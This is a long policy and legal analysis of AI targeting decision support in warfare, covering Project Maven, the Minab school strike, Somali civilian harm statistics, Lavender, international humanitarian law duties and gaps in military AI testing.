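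The display could not have retrieved the 2019 remarks from a system that Maven was not connected to, and at best could have shown a warning that such a system existed. It also could not have shown staff which old entries were wrong, because old evidence about a building is often still correct. If most entries carried the same age warning, officers would soon stop reading it. Commanders could prevent this by blocking approval of old entries until someone had rechecked them, but they would then have to accept a shorter list or a later attack.

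If CNN's sources are right that officials heard warnings about old intelligence and went ahead, a date on the screen would not have helped either, because they already had, at least in general terms, the information the card would have shown.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

We cannot estimate how often targeting with Maven goes wrong from one strike. According to The Contrarian's *Civilian Deaths Still Shadow Precision Warfare*, Cooper told senators that Centcom had one active investigation of civilian casualties among more than 13,600 strikes in the Iran war. He also acknowledged that the command had not investigated public reports of damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare facilities, so these figures do not give an error rate.

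Shabibi's analysis, which Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026, covers an earlier and longer period. According to Manson, Maven's image recognition arrived at an American base in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars compared alleged US strikes in the two years before and after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures, and dividing them gives the last row of the table.

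| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Much of the increase in civilian deaths is associated with the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. By this estimate, 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes and 19 reflect more deaths per strike.

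The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. About nine of the 64 earlier strikes (one in seven) were harmful, compared with about 31 of the 153 later ones (one in five). With numbers this small, the true change in the share of harmful strikes could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17. Harmful strikes killed an average of between two and three people in both periods.

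Airwars relies largely on local reports, and its totals depend on which incidents it attributes to American forces. Its *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page from 2025, gives a range of 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007. The four years in the new comparison add up to at least 104 deaths, more than the lower figure for the whole campaign. The new analysis covers "alleged" strikes, so it probably counts incidents that the older range leaves out, although Airwars may also have revised its records. Observers may also have become better at reporting strikes after 2017, which could explain some of the increase.

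Any of several other changes at about the same time could have raised both the number of strikes and the risk of each one. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration relaxed rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to use private contractors more widely.

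Strikes also appear to have been rising before the software was in use. The War Horse, citing Airwars data, gives 19 strikes for 2016. If the two counts use the same definition, up to 45 of the 64 earlier strikes took place in 2017, before Maven arrived. The average for the next two years was about 76 a year. On these figures, annual strikes more than doubled before Maven, then rose by roughly another two thirds.

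Comparing only deaths per strike would not isolate the software's effect either. Maven is meant partly to find more targets faster, so some of the additional strikes may result from it. Adjusting for the number of strikes would remove that part of its effect, but making no adjustment would attribute the effects of the new rules to the software. Shabibi acknowledges the other causes and considers it almost impossible to establish AI's role across enough cases. His narrower claim, that there is no evidence the software reduced harm, is sound for Somalia. The headline's phrase "saw increased civilian harm" accurately describes the order of events, but readers could easily take it as a claim about cause.

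The Somali record is also of little use for judging the Maven of 2026. According to Manson, the first models correctly detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10 per cent. She does not give those figures for Somalia, where the developers had obtained much of their training video, so the models may have performed better there. Those early models searched drone footage, whereas the present platform also ranks targets from databases and proposes weapons.

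A better comparison would need a record, for each strike, of whether Maven had found, labelled or ranked the target. Researchers could then compare strikes made with and without the software in the same months and under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses this information. According to Airwars, the first such public disclosure came in February 2024, when Schuyler Moore, then Centcom's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq. The US military later admitted that those strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

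## What international humanitarian law requires of the people who decide

International humanitarian law (IHL) judges attackers largely by what they knew and could have found out before they attacked. A strike that kills civilians is therefore not automatically unlawful, even when it hits the wrong building. The information that a decision support system shows or hides can affect whether an attack is lawful. The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

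### The treaty rules

Under Article 48, the rule of distinction, armed forces must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warehouse that an army has emptied and handed to an aid agency normally meets neither condition.

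When there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, Article 50(1) requires attackers to treat that person as one. Article 52(3) contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilians, and names schools as an example.

International humanitarian law permits some incidental harm to civilians in an attack on a military objective. Article 51(5)(b), the rule of proportionality, prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

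Article 57, on precautions, requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Article 36 requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances.

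More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign, so the treaty bound none of the three in the 2026 war. India, Pakistan and Turkey are also not parties. Customary law, which comes from what states generally do and accept as binding, still applies to all six states. In its 2005 study, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) listed distinction, proportionality and precautions as customary rules, and the United States and Israel accept the core of all three. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the verification duty likely to be customary in wars between states and in wars with armed groups.

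The presumption of civilian status is less settled as customary law. In 2015 the Pentagon's lawyers wrote in their Law of War Manual that customary law contained no such presumption. They revised the manual in July 2023 to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Lawyers also dispute whether customary law requires weapons reviews, although the United States has carried them out under its own rules since the 1970s.

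### From legal duties to displays

The Protocol contains no rules about screens, so the right-hand column below is an inference from the middle one. It assumes that an officer must be given the facts she is required to weigh.

| Rule | What the person must know and judge | What the system should show |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction (Articles 48 and 52) | What the object contributes to military action now, and what destroying it would gain | Present use, separately from type, with the evidence for each |
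| Doubt (50 and 52) | Whether real doubt remains about civilian status | Evidence against the label, and sources nobody has searched |
| Proportionality (51 and 57) | The likely harm, the likely military gain, and whether the harm is excessive | A range of possible harm, the assumptions behind it, and how it changes with the time of day |
| Constant care (57) | How the operation as a whole affects civilians | Homes, schools and hospitals near all planned activity |
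| Verification (57) | Which further checks are feasible | The age and origin of each piece of evidence, and the time left |
| Cancellation (57) | Whether new facts overturn the earlier decision | Changes since approval, and a control that can still stop the attack |
| Weapons review (36) | Whether normal use would break the law | Error rates in the expected conditions, known limits and the version tested |

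The duty to cancel an attack continues after an officer approves it. While the attack can still be stopped, someone has to watch for new information and have a way to stop it, even if software handles every step from approval to launch.

How much checking the law requires depends on the meaning of "feasible". Negotiators and later commentators have generally taken it to mean "practicable or practically possible", taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf interprets this to mean that an army must take a precaution when the benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage, such as a delay, greater danger to its own troops or a lost chance to hit the target. He adds that this comparison need not follow the same standard as proportionality. His reading allows armies to omit some practicable checks, but not useful ones that would hardly hinder their operations.

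### Doubt and probability

A display may label a building "military storage, 0.95". Even if well calibrated, that score shows only how likely the label is to be right. The law requires the officer to decide whether the building contributes to military action today and whether destroying it would bring a definite advantage. A model trained to recognise fenced warehouses may have learned nothing about either question.

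Additional Protocol I does not set a percentage at which doubt begins. When Britain ratified it, it declared that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only if substantial doubt remains after commanders have assessed the available information. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered whether it was reasonable in the circumstances to believe that the person attacked was a combatant. Both are standards for judging a decision, and a model's confidence score from 0 to 1 cannot establish whether either has been met.

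Two proposals with the same score can leave very different amounts of doubt. One score of 0.95 might be based on this morning's image and an independent report, and another on a single photograph taken ten years ago. An officer who receives the second proposal has more reason to look further. Whether an easy check is available also matters. If one telephone call could establish whether a building is a school, an officer who has time to make the call and does not is in a weak legal position even if the score is 0.99.

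If software lists 200 buildings as military objectives, each with a well-calibrated score of 0.95, a commander who approves all of them on the score alone should expect ten to be civilian, without knowing which ten. If comparing each building with a new image takes 15 minutes, ten analysts could check the list in five hours. For fixed buildings in a planned attack, it would be hard to argue that such a check was infeasible. If a list compiled by hand would contain 20 mistakes, that would be a good reason to prefer the software's list, but the duty to check it would remain.

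Armies can still set a minimum score for targets. A commander might forbid anyone to approve a target scored below 0.9, which would make decisions more consistent and give investigators a rule to check them against. But staff may come to treat a score of 0.9 as permission to approve the target. A minimum score can screen out weak proposals, but those that pass still need a legal decision.

Another difficulty is whose doubt counts. If only the approving officer's own doubt mattered, a display that hid the age of its evidence would make attacks easier to justify, because she would feel sure. The duty to verify largely prevents this by requiring her to look for reasons to doubt. In Minab, an analyst within the US government had expressed doubt in 2019, but it may never have reached the people who approved the strike.

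### Harm that is "excessive"

Software can help estimate how many civilians an attack may kill, but even a good estimate can mislead when it is shown as a single figure. "Expected civilian deaths: 6" could mean that six people will almost certainly die, or that there is a four in five chance that nobody dies and a one in five chance that 30 people do, perhaps because a clinic sometimes uses the building. In the second case, an officer who knew about the clinic could postpone the attack.

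Comparing expected civilian harm with military advantage is harder to automate. Lives and military gains have no common unit, and the value of destroying a bridge depends on the commander's plan and on what the enemy will do next. Two reasonable commanders can accept the same estimates and still disagree about whether six civilian deaths are excessive. A program could reproduce past decisions about such cases, but it would also reproduce any mistakes in them.

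Many armed forces set a threshold of expected civilian deaths above which a more senior officer must decide whether to attack. This is a sensible way to assign authority, but it becomes dangerous if officers treat any attack below the threshold as proportionate, since even one expected death can be excessive when the military gain is trivial.

### Lavender and the origins of false positives

Wolf divides target verification into three stages: legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. Legal qualification determines which people or objects an army may lawfully attack. Classification determines whether a particular person or object belongs to such a class. Identification and location then connect the name on the list to a person in a particular place. A mistake at any stage can cause an attack on a civilian, and Wolf argues that the duty to verify therefore covers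 all three.

Wolf's test case is Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza. Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Abraham, Lavender analysed data on most residents of Gaza, rated each from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that they belonged to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and proposed those above a threshold as targets. Wolf uses the account as an illustration and does not assume that it is accurate.

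**Legal qualification.** Wolf thinks that people, not Lavender, probably decided that operatives of the two groups were lawful targets. But that decision can enter the software through its training data. One of Abraham's sources said that developers had trained the model on data about employees of Gaza's Hamas-run interior security ministry, whom he did not regard as fighters. If so, the model may have learned to find people who resembled civil servants. A test against the same labels would not reveal the mistake, because the model would score well for reproducing it. Whoever labels the training examples therefore takes part in a legal decision, perhaps without a lawyer present.

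Before the software rates anyone, an army chooses a classification method, such as human analysts or software with a human check, and then the features that count as evidence. Abraham's sources said that police officers, civil defence workers and relatives of militants sometimes had communication patterns like those of operatives. The army also chooses a threshold. Raising it to avoid mistakes lets more real operatives escape notice, which Wolf counts as a military disadvantage.

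The sources said that checks had found Lavender wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, and that it had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. Those figures would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked, but the checks covered a sample and the number marked varied with the threshold.

In the account Wolf relates, the human operator checked only that the proposed target was male, because the groups had no known female operatives. Wolf describes this as testing one feature and leaving the rest of the classification unexamined. Suppose Lavender marks 100 people, ten of them wrongly, and five of those ten are women. The operator removes the five women, but the other five mistakes remain among the 95 names, and spending longer checking each target's sex would not find them.

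The last stage reportedly used another program, Where's Daddy?, which tracked people on the list and alerted operators when they reached home. The target may still be absent when the strike happens, because a relative may have his phone or he may have left after the alert. Abraham's sources described attacks on homes where the target was absent. If software classifies and locates people correctly nine times in ten each, and the errors are independent, the intended kind of person will be in the intended place in only about 81 of 100 attacks. Waiting until someone is at home also makes it more likely that his family will be there, which affects proportionality even when the identification is right.

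Wolf notes that existing procedures normally require either classification or identification. A soldier who encounters an armed fighter only has to classify him, and a team sent after a named commander only has to identify him. A system like Lavender requires both, at different times and from different data. An army that simply adds it to an old procedure may therefore check one step and overlook the other.

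### Israel's denials

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute Abraham's account. In a statement published by The Guardian in April 2024, they denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. They described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces could attack. The IDF said analysts had to examine each target independently, and officers had to assess the expected civilian harm and military advantage in each case. Abraham's sources had instead described a general permission, early in the war, to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on one junior operative.

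The IDF have been more open about another system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommends buildings and other sites rather than people. In November 2023, they said on their website that it produces targets quickly and gives recommendations to a human analyst. So the public dispute is mainly about Lavender and about how thoroughly people checked each system's output.

Parts of the two accounts are compatible. A database that cross-references sources could also produce a rating, and an army could require an independent examination that some units skipped under pressure. Abraham's sources spoke of checks lasting about 20 seconds. Wolf also cites a December 2024 Washington Post investigation for the reported check, but the underlying records remain secret. Logs of what each analyst opened, how long the review took and how many proposals they rejected would settle much of the dispute.

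According to Wolf, Israel also argues that critics should consider the whole targeting process, in which staff verify the software's proposals as they would any others. This is a fair objection to judging an army by one program, but the same verification may not be enough if the software makes new kinds of mistake or sends the same staff ten times as many proposals. Wolf concludes that some precautions have to be taken outside the human operator's work, including choosing a slower method when it produces fewer false positives.

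### The argument that decision support improves compliance

The law professor Michael Schmitt, writing on Gospel and Lavender in 2024, observed that an analyst could do the same task by hand, though usually without "comparable speed and comprehensiveness". The case for decision support as a help to compliance builds on that kind of advantage:

1. The duties to verify targets and estimate civilian harm depend on information.
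2. Software can find and combine relevant information that staff would otherwise miss.
3. This information corrects more mistakes than the software introduces.
4. Staff use the information, and any time they save, to check targets more carefully.
5. Therefore fewer attacks hit civilians by mistake, and compliance improves.

The first premise is a sound reading of the law. The next three are empirical. The second is well supported, because nobody could look through all the imagery modern armies collect. Whether the third holds depends on the system and the place, because a model that does well in one theatre may do badly in another. The fourth is the weakest, since a headquarters may attack more targets or cut staff instead.

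Even if all four premises hold, better results do not guarantee compliance, because an officer who skips a feasible check breaches her duty even if the target turns out to be military. The argument is strongest for tools that help with checking, such as software that compares old and new images of a building and reports any changes.

### The argument that it erodes judgement

Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey warned in *The "Need" for Speed* (2024) of the cost to civilians when armed forces adopt these systems without regulation. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) develops the concern in more detail. The argument runs roughly as follows:

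1. IHL requires people to make judgements that depend on context, and these take training, information and time.
2. Decision support increases the speed and number of proposals, leaving less time for each.
3. Users defer to the output, or cannot see when it is unreliable.
4. Someone who cannot test the basis of a proposal is not making the judgement that the law requires.
5. Therefore decision support weakens compliance.

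The second and third premises are empirical. For the second, Human Rights Watch cites Project ASGARD, a British targeting system that forces tried out in Estonia in 2025. Its promoters said it cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. This shows what armies want from such systems, but a shorter cycle leaves less time for judgement only if it shortens the checking.

The claim that users defer is too strong as a general rule. West Point cadets seldom followed wrong advice about aircraft, and Israeli personnel in a realistic targeting experiment tended to resist an algorithm's recommendations. The claim that users cannot tell when a system is unreliable is more convincing, because it does not depend on their attitudes. Even a sceptical officer has nothing to test an undated label against. Human Rights Watch describes such an officer as applying the law to a picture of the situation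 that may be wrong in ways the interface does not show.

Defenders can contest the fourth premise, which is a legal claim. Commanders have always relied on reports they could not check themselves, and IHL requires them to act reasonably on the information available. But a commander can ask an analyst how she knows something, and can learn over months whose reports are good. Relying on software is reasonable in the same way only if someone has established how it performs in the conditions in which it is being used and can tell the commander what a given proposal is based on.

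Human Rights Watch adds that a party that chooses a faster method of warfare should not be able to use the resulting lack of time as an excuse for checking less. This is in tension with Wolf's account of feasibility, in which armies may weigh the military disadvantage of delay. The tension is easier to resolve if one considers whether the party chose its deadline. A crew facing an incoming missile did not, but a headquarters planning to hit a fixed building on the first day of a war did, at least in part, and would have to explain what it stood to lose by waiting another day. Delay may be a real disadvantage, as when surprise is essential, but it should then count only for that target and not for the whole list of targets.

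Both arguments can be right about different headquarters. They differ on whether checking gets better or worse after the software is introduced, which someone could measure by inserting known errors into target lists prepared with and without it.

### Whether decision support needs a weapons review

Article 36 requires legal review of new weapons and any new "means or method of warfare". A program that proposes targets is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, and armies do not submit maps, binoculars or spreadsheets for legal review. If every tool that informed an attack needed review, the duty would have no clear limit. Decision support software is also rarely unlawful in itself, since a headquarters can use the same software carefully or carelessly.

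The case for review rests mainly on the word "method". If an army builds its target lists around software that rates people, the software has changed how the army fights as well as what information it has. Klaudia Klonowska argued in 2020 that Article 36 reviews should extend to AI decision support systems. A workable test would be based on the system's function. Software that nominates or ranks targets would need a review, particularly if the people approving its proposals have no separate source of information, but software that schedules fuel deliveries would not. Under that test, an update that changes which targets the software proposes could require another review.

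A review would have limits, because lawyers can approve a classifier for detecting tanks in open desert and a unit can then use it in a town. Human Rights Watch warns that legal reviews lack adequate information when armies adopt systems faster than they can test them, and that data from one war may be a poor guide to another. It also argues that attackers cannot meet their other duties if they cannot foresee how a system will perform. So even a state that rejects a review under Article 36 needs much of the same information before its commanders can verify targets with the software.

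### Who answers for an error

A wrong recommendation can involve at least four parties, and the law treats them differently.

An analyst or officer who approves a target is criminally responsible for a war crime only if she had the required state of mind. An honest and reasonable mistake about the facts is normally a defence. She may therefore avoid prosecution if a display made a civilian building look military, though she could still face discipline for skipping a required check.

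Commanders have duties of their own when they plan or decide on an attack. Article 86 also makes them responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that it was happening or about to happen, and did not take feasible steps to prevent it. This rule is hard to apply to software, because a program is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, but it is easier to apply to a commander who learns that her staff approve proposals in 20 seconds and does nothing about it.

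IHL places few direct duties on the companies that develop these systems. A programmer who knowingly helped someone commit a war crime could be an accomplice, but ordinary carelessness would not be enough. Contracts and civil liability may cover more conduct, although American courts give considerable protection to defence contractors that meet the government's specifications.

The state has the broadest responsibility. Under Article 91, a party to a conflict answers for all acts by members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation. It can breach the duty to verify through a combination of failures, even if no individual committed a crime, and proving the breach does not require identifying the reviewer who should have noticed the mistake.

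The NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 shows how these rules can apply in practice. American planners meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office, but they located it wrongly and checked the address against databases that did not show where the embassy was. A committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets. It still recommended no criminal investigation because, in its view, the aircrew had been given the wrong target and senior leaders had received wrong information from another agency. The United States paid China $28 million for the building and paid the victims and their families $4.5 million. The CIA dismissed one officer.

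In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that its crew had mistaken for a building held by the Taliban. The Pentagon's inquiry found that some personnel had violated the law of armed conflict, but concluded that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to strike a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people without criminal charges. The United States acknowledged the error, but no court examined whether the checks made before the attack had been adequate. Software that spreads a decision over more people, databases and companies is likely to make that harder to examine, unless it also records what each person relied on.

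### The UN mission's finding on Minab

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022, reached a more serious conclusion about the school in Minab. In its report of 14 September 2026, it found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. According to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), the mission concluded that the school building "was the intended point of impact" and ruled out a stray missile or incidental damage from an attack on the neighbouring compound.

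The finding depends on the difference between negligence and recklessness. A negligent attacker fails to notice a risk she should have noticed, while a reckless one is aware of the risk and attacks anyway. The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* quotes passages in which the mission wrote that the failure to update the targeting databases and confirm the building's status was more than negligence. It found that the United States had attacked while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States "acted wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness".

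The mission's finding goes further than Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), which in March treated the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. A state can commit that breach through carelessness alone, but the mission's finding requires awareness, and the passages in these reports do not identify who in the American chain of command had it. An official who knew that many database entries were old was aware of a general risk. The hardest step in the argument is establishing whether that amounts to awareness of a substantial risk at this building. A state's knowledge can also be spread across several offices, whereas a criminal court would need to find that a particular defendant had it.

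Article 51(4) defines indiscriminate attacks to include those not directed at a specific military objective, so the term could apply even to precise missiles aimed at one building. The mission found no evidence of military use of the school. A defence lawyer could answer that the planners did aim at a specific military objective, a naval facility, and were wrong about what stood there. Much would then depend on whether their belief was reasonable given the checks they made.

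"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal conviction requires. The mission drew on 73 interviews, satellite images, photographs and video for its report as a whole. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) says that the mission contacted Washington three times and received no reply. If so, the mission had to infer what American planners knew from other evidence. The Pentagon could test that inference by publishing its own inquiry.

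The mission is not a court and its report is not binding, although prosecutors could use the evidence. The International Criminal Court has no obvious route to a case. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined it, so the court would need Iran to accept its jurisdiction or a Security Council referral, which the United States could veto. The court's statute also generally requires intent and knowledge, not just recklessness.

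The US government has not publicly answered the legal reasoning. The Business Times reported that the Pentagon declined to comment on an outside organisation's report and said its investigation was continuing. Anna Kelly, a White House spokeswoman, said the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. President Trump had said in June that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose. The mission's finding does not depend on anyone intending to hit a school, so his statement, even if true, would not contradict it. The Council discussed the report on 21 September.

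### The UN talks

Governments discuss military AI at the UN in two processes. The older one, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, concerns lethal autonomous weapons. Its group of experts has a mandate to formulate, by consensus, elements of a possible instrument in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. The mandate leaves open whether the instrument would be binding. Software that leaves approval to a person falls largely outside the group's work, even if the person approves everything.

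The General Assembly's process covers military AI more broadly, including decision support. Under resolution 80/58, states and other participants held informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Such exchanges let governments compare how they apply existing law, but they are not treaty negotiations. For now, the rules for decision support are the general ones in the Protocol and in customary law.

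At the June meeting, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on safeguards such as meaningful human control and limits on speed and scale. It also wanted states to discuss how precautions in attack apply to military AI. The moratorium would be difficult to define, because a government could argue that its software only informs decisions and that officers base them on their own judgement. Drafters would also have to decide whether to exempt software used only to find reasons not to attack. An agreed standard for precautions could avoid both problems by specifying what staff must verify and record before an attack, whatever software they use.

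## What existing tests and assessments leave out

A commander cannot reasonably rely on software that proposes targets without knowing how often its users catch its mistakes. Armed forces test new equipment in two stages. In developmental testing, engineers check a system against its specifications while still building it. In operational testing, ordinary crews use it under realistic conditions. Each American armed service runs its own operational tests, and the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, oversees those of the larger programmes.

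### What official guidance asks testers to measure

The Pentagon's office for AI and data announced four non-binding frameworks for testing AI in May 2024 (CDAO, 2024). They cover the model by itself, the people who use it (human-systems integration), the equipment around it, and its performance under operational conditions.

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which is binding on the Department of Defense's organisations, requires the services' test agencies to evaluate how usable a system is, whether users can predict what it will do, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Testers must also keep a set of test data that the developers never see, including cases unlike the training data.

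The manual's wording is weaker where it requires testers to evaluate "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system", because a crew with great confidence in a poor classifier would satisfy it. In the same list, "workload" means how much work the system can handle, although the manual elsewhere calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. The manual does not set the share of errors that a crew must catch.

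The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists calibrated trust among the things to test early to avoid costly rework. It also warns against failing to account for automation bias. The guidebook acknowledges that testers generally lack measures for determining whether a model's data match the conditions in which it will operate. They will probably have to rely on expert judgement until later tests produce results.

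Britain's main rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. It covers every defence project that includes AI, whether or not a weapon is involved. Projects must involve users in testing, including after software updates and retraining. Training must help users judge how far to trust the system under different conditions, and should include unusual cases that force them to return to older ways of working.

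JSP 936 is stronger than the American manual on updates and trust, but it also has weaknesses. It recommends ("should") rather than requires ("must") that a relevant expert check AI output that supports important or risky decisions. The human-factors process it makes compulsory for military equipment does not specifically address AI. A cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development.

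The American manual took effect on 9 December 2024. A May 2025 order cut most of the office that issued the manual but did not withdraw the manual itself. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has amended it since. Britain's Ministry of Defence promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review of the November 2024 version was due by November 2026.

### Seven suspected gaps

A common complaint is that developers measure a model's accuracy but leave out its users. Participants in a 2021 workshop, reported in ARLIS's *Should You Rely on That AI* (2024), called neglect of the human element the greatest challenge in developing AI and autonomous systems. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, lists human-AI teaming among the shortcomings in testing. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues argue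 in *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) that established ways of testing with users need adapting for AI that requires monitoring after it enters service. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) describes its measures of human-autonomy teaming as not yet comprehensive or mature. These sources are good evidence that the methods are underdeveloped, but they don't show that every programme tests without operators.

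Even fewer published tests examine what happens when a system fails to give an alert. The West Point experiment could not detect errors of omission, and Chan's study of ship identification scored only right and wrong recommendations. The American manual requires a figure for recall, the share of real targets that a model finds, but this does not measure whether the crew noticed the targets it missed.

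Few experiments have tested experienced operators. Many of the participants were cadets, trainees or civilians, and the senior officers in Lushenko's research gave opinions about systems they did not operate. But Helldin and colleagues tested fighter pilots, and 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a targeting system. None of these experiments observed a professional crew several hours into a busy watch.

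Public evidence does not confirm that armed forces skip retesting after updates. Britain's JSP 936 requires tests of both old and new behaviour whenever developers update a model, and the American manual requires criteria that trigger new tests after fielding. The programme manager sets those criteria and is also responsible for keeping to a budget and schedule. Neither Britain nor the United States publishes a record of how often updates lead to a new test with users. One older system, Patriot, did undergo an eight-month retest in 2012 and 2013.

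Decision support software is largely exempt from the senior review in Directive 3000.09, but it is still subject to operational testing. The Department of Defense manual counts any software or tool that uses AI as an AI-enabled system, but it excludes generative AI until test methods for it mature. The manual's procedures therefore do not cover the language models that analysts use alongside Maven, even when those models summarise the intelligence behind a proposed target. The department's general testing rules presumably still apply to them.

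Civilian harm only partly feeds back into design. The manual requires testers to evaluate the consequences of possible errors and to record unexpected outcomes, but not to count misidentified civilians. After Minab, Palantir added tools for checking intelligence, so harm can lead to a redesign. But designers can learn little from incidents that nobody investigates, and Centcom had not looked into public reports of damage to schools and healthcare facilities in Iran. The Pentagon has also cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose purpose is to apply lessons from civilian deaths to training and operations.

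Secrecy is the easiest gap to confirm. By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the office's website, according to a letter from members of Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). In Britain, the second part of JSP 936, which contains its toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for an ethics tool made with the ministry's research laboratory. Armed forces have good reason to hide a radar's weaknesses from an enemy, but they could publish a summary of how often crews caught planted errors and leave out the details an enemy would want. Secrecy also makes the other gaps hard to judge, because someone may have run a test without publishing it.

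### Why a better model can produce worse decisions

Testing the model and the operator separately gives little information about how accurate they will be together. Suppose the model is right in 90 per cent of cases and the operator, working alone, in 80 per cent, and she chooses between the two answers when they disagree. If they are never wrong on the same case, the pair's accuracy could range from 70 per cent, if she always chooses the wrong answer, to 100 per cent, if she always chooses the right one. The separate figures do not show which cases each gets wrong or how she settles a disagreement.

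In an example with invented numbers, a model labels 1,000 tracks and gets 100 wrong. The operator catches 54 of the 60 obvious errors and 16 of the 40 subtle ones. She also overturns nine correct labels. An update then removes 50 of the obvious errors and adds no new ones.

| | Old model | New model, same checking | New model, less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 90% | 95% | 95% |
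| Wrong labels | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong labels caught | 70 | 25 | 10 |
| Correct labels overturned | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Wrong final decisions | 39 | 34 | 44 |

If she checks as carefully as before, the update helps, although the share of errors she catches drops from 70 to 50 per cent. The share falls because most of the obvious errors have gone. In the last column, she has learned that the new model is usually right and looks less closely. She catches six of the ten obvious errors and four of the 40 subtle ones. The model makes half as many mistakes as before, but the number of wrong decisions rises from 39 to 44.

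An update that only removes errors, unlike the incompatible updates that Bansal and colleagues studied, can make the final decisions worse only if the user's behaviour changes. A test of the model alone would not measure that change and would show accuracy improving from 90 to 95 per cent.

The total number of errors can also fall while serious errors increase. If the old pair's 39 mistakes included two airliners labelled hostile and the new pair's 34 included six, few commanders would call the update an improvement, so testers have to count serious errors separately.

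### How many clean trials are enough

Counting grave errors is difficult because they should be rare. Suppose a crew makes the wrong decision with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a mistake is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the highest error rate that a clean run leaves plausible, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5 per cent. For small *p*, the solution is approximately

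p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

After a run of trials without a mistake, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is the rate at which a clean run of that length would happen one time in 20. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials with no mistakes, about 4,700 with one, or about 6,300 with two.

The rule gives a quick check on small tests. Tennebø's data included only 16 heavy rockets. If a classifier had labelled all 16 correctly, the result would have shown only that its error rate for such rockets was probably below 17 per cent. Even that estimate assumes that the 16 rounds were independent, although they came from one session.

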